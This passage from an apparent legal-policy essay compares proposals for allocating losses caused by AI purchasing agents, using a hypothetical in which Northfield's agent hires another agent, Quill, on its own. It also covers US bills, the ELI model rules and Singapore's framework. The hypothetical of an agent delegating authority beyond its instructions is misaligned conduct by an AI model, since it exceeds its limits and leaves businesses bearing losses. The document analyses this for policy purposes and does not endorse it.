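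The legislation described in a draft summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would forbid an agent to pass on its authority without the user's "express, specific, and revocable consent". That rule would have stopped Northfield's agent from hiring Quill on its own. But the office describes the legislation as covering consumer-facing agents, and a manufacturer's purchasing agent is not consumer-facing. Penalties collected by the FTC also would not compensate Harbor.

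Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 3. According to *Three Bills, Three Theories* (Nair, 2026), it would direct NIST to set standards for agent inventories, tamper-proof logs and continuous checks on agents' actions. The standards would be mandatory for federal contractors and voluntary for other companies. The bill resembles Srinivasan's logging proposal but has no liability rule. Neither bill would tell a court how to divide a loss between two companies.

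### Model rules, guidance and existing law

The European Law Institute (ELI) adopted model rules on digital assistants on April 15, 2025. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) describes a framework for AI applications in consumer transactions, meant to empower and protect consumers. Northfield, Quill and Harbor are all businesses, so the rules wouldn't allocate their losses. A legislature could extend the rules to cover losses between businesses, but businesses can usually read contracts, set limits and buy insurance, which weakens the case for giving them the same protection. However, a small firm buying a standard agent may have little more bargaining power than a consumer. ELI's follow-up project on contract terms, which includes the draft business terms with options A to D, runs until March 2027.

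Singapore published its framework for agentic AI on January 22, 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide, so it doesn't make anyone liable. In a negligence case, Harbor could still cite it as evidence that a careful deployer restricts what its agent can do, and Northfield would have to explain why the only limit on its agent was in the agent's instructions.

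Guidance without penalties may do little to change a careless company's behavior, but a government can revise it faster than a statute. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, calls the framework a "living document" and invites companies to submit feedback and case studies.

Courts could also adapt existing law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement shows how much contract and negligence law can cover, and US judges extended old principles about checks to cases involving hacked email without waiting for a statute. This approach probably leaves Harbor with most of the loss in the Northfield order, and usually with a claim against Quill in the Quill variant. If courts divide losses by fault, both the buyer and the supplier have a reason to take care.

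Kolt objects that agency law's usual tools, such as monitoring and incentives, may not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly, and he argues for new technical and legal infrastructure. Courts can fairly answer that people made Northfield's decisions about limits and Harbor's decisions about telephone calls, and that those decisions were easy to examine. But courts have no good answer when logs are missing or the liable company is insolvent, because they can't recreate the logs or supply the money.

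A legislature could therefore let courts divide the fault, but require logs of what an agent read and sent, and a financial guarantee for agents that can make large purchases. Both companies would still have a reason to take care. These rules would suit disputes like Northfield's better than strict liability or legal personality would, though arguing over each company's percentage of the fault would still be expensive.

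### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who pays in the Northfield order | Who pays in the Quill variant | Who gains a reason to take care | Evidence needed | If the liable company can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law alone | Probably Harbor, perhaps with a share for Northfield | Usually Quill | Buyer and supplier, if courts divide the loss | What each company did | Harbor usually bears the loss |
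| Srinivasan's rule for chains | Little change | One or both agents' developers | Developers | Handoff logs and agent identity | Another developer may pay, except under proportional fault |
| Strict liability | Northfield, with a possible reduction for Harbor's carelessness | Quill, possibly also Northfield | Deployers, and Harbor if its carelessness counts | Which agent caused the loss | Harbor bears the loss |
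| Personality with assets | Northfield's AI company, if it bought through one | Quill's AI company, if it bought through one | Owners, at least up to their investment | Signed records of the agent's actions | Harbor relies on the AI company's capital and any duty to add more |
| Registration and a bond | As under existing law | As under existing law | Registered companies and their guarantors | Registry entry, plus proof of liability | The bond pays up to its limit |
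| AI AGENT Act | No change | No change | Providers of consumer agents | Agents' records, for the FTC | No compensation for Harbor |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No change | No change | Mainly federal contractors | Would improve logs | No compensation for Harbor |
| ELI's 2025 model rules | No change | No change | Businesses dealing with consumers | Not applicable to these companies | No compensation for Harbor |
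| Singapore's framework | No direct change | No direct change | Deployers that follow it | May help prove carelessness | No compensation for Harbor |
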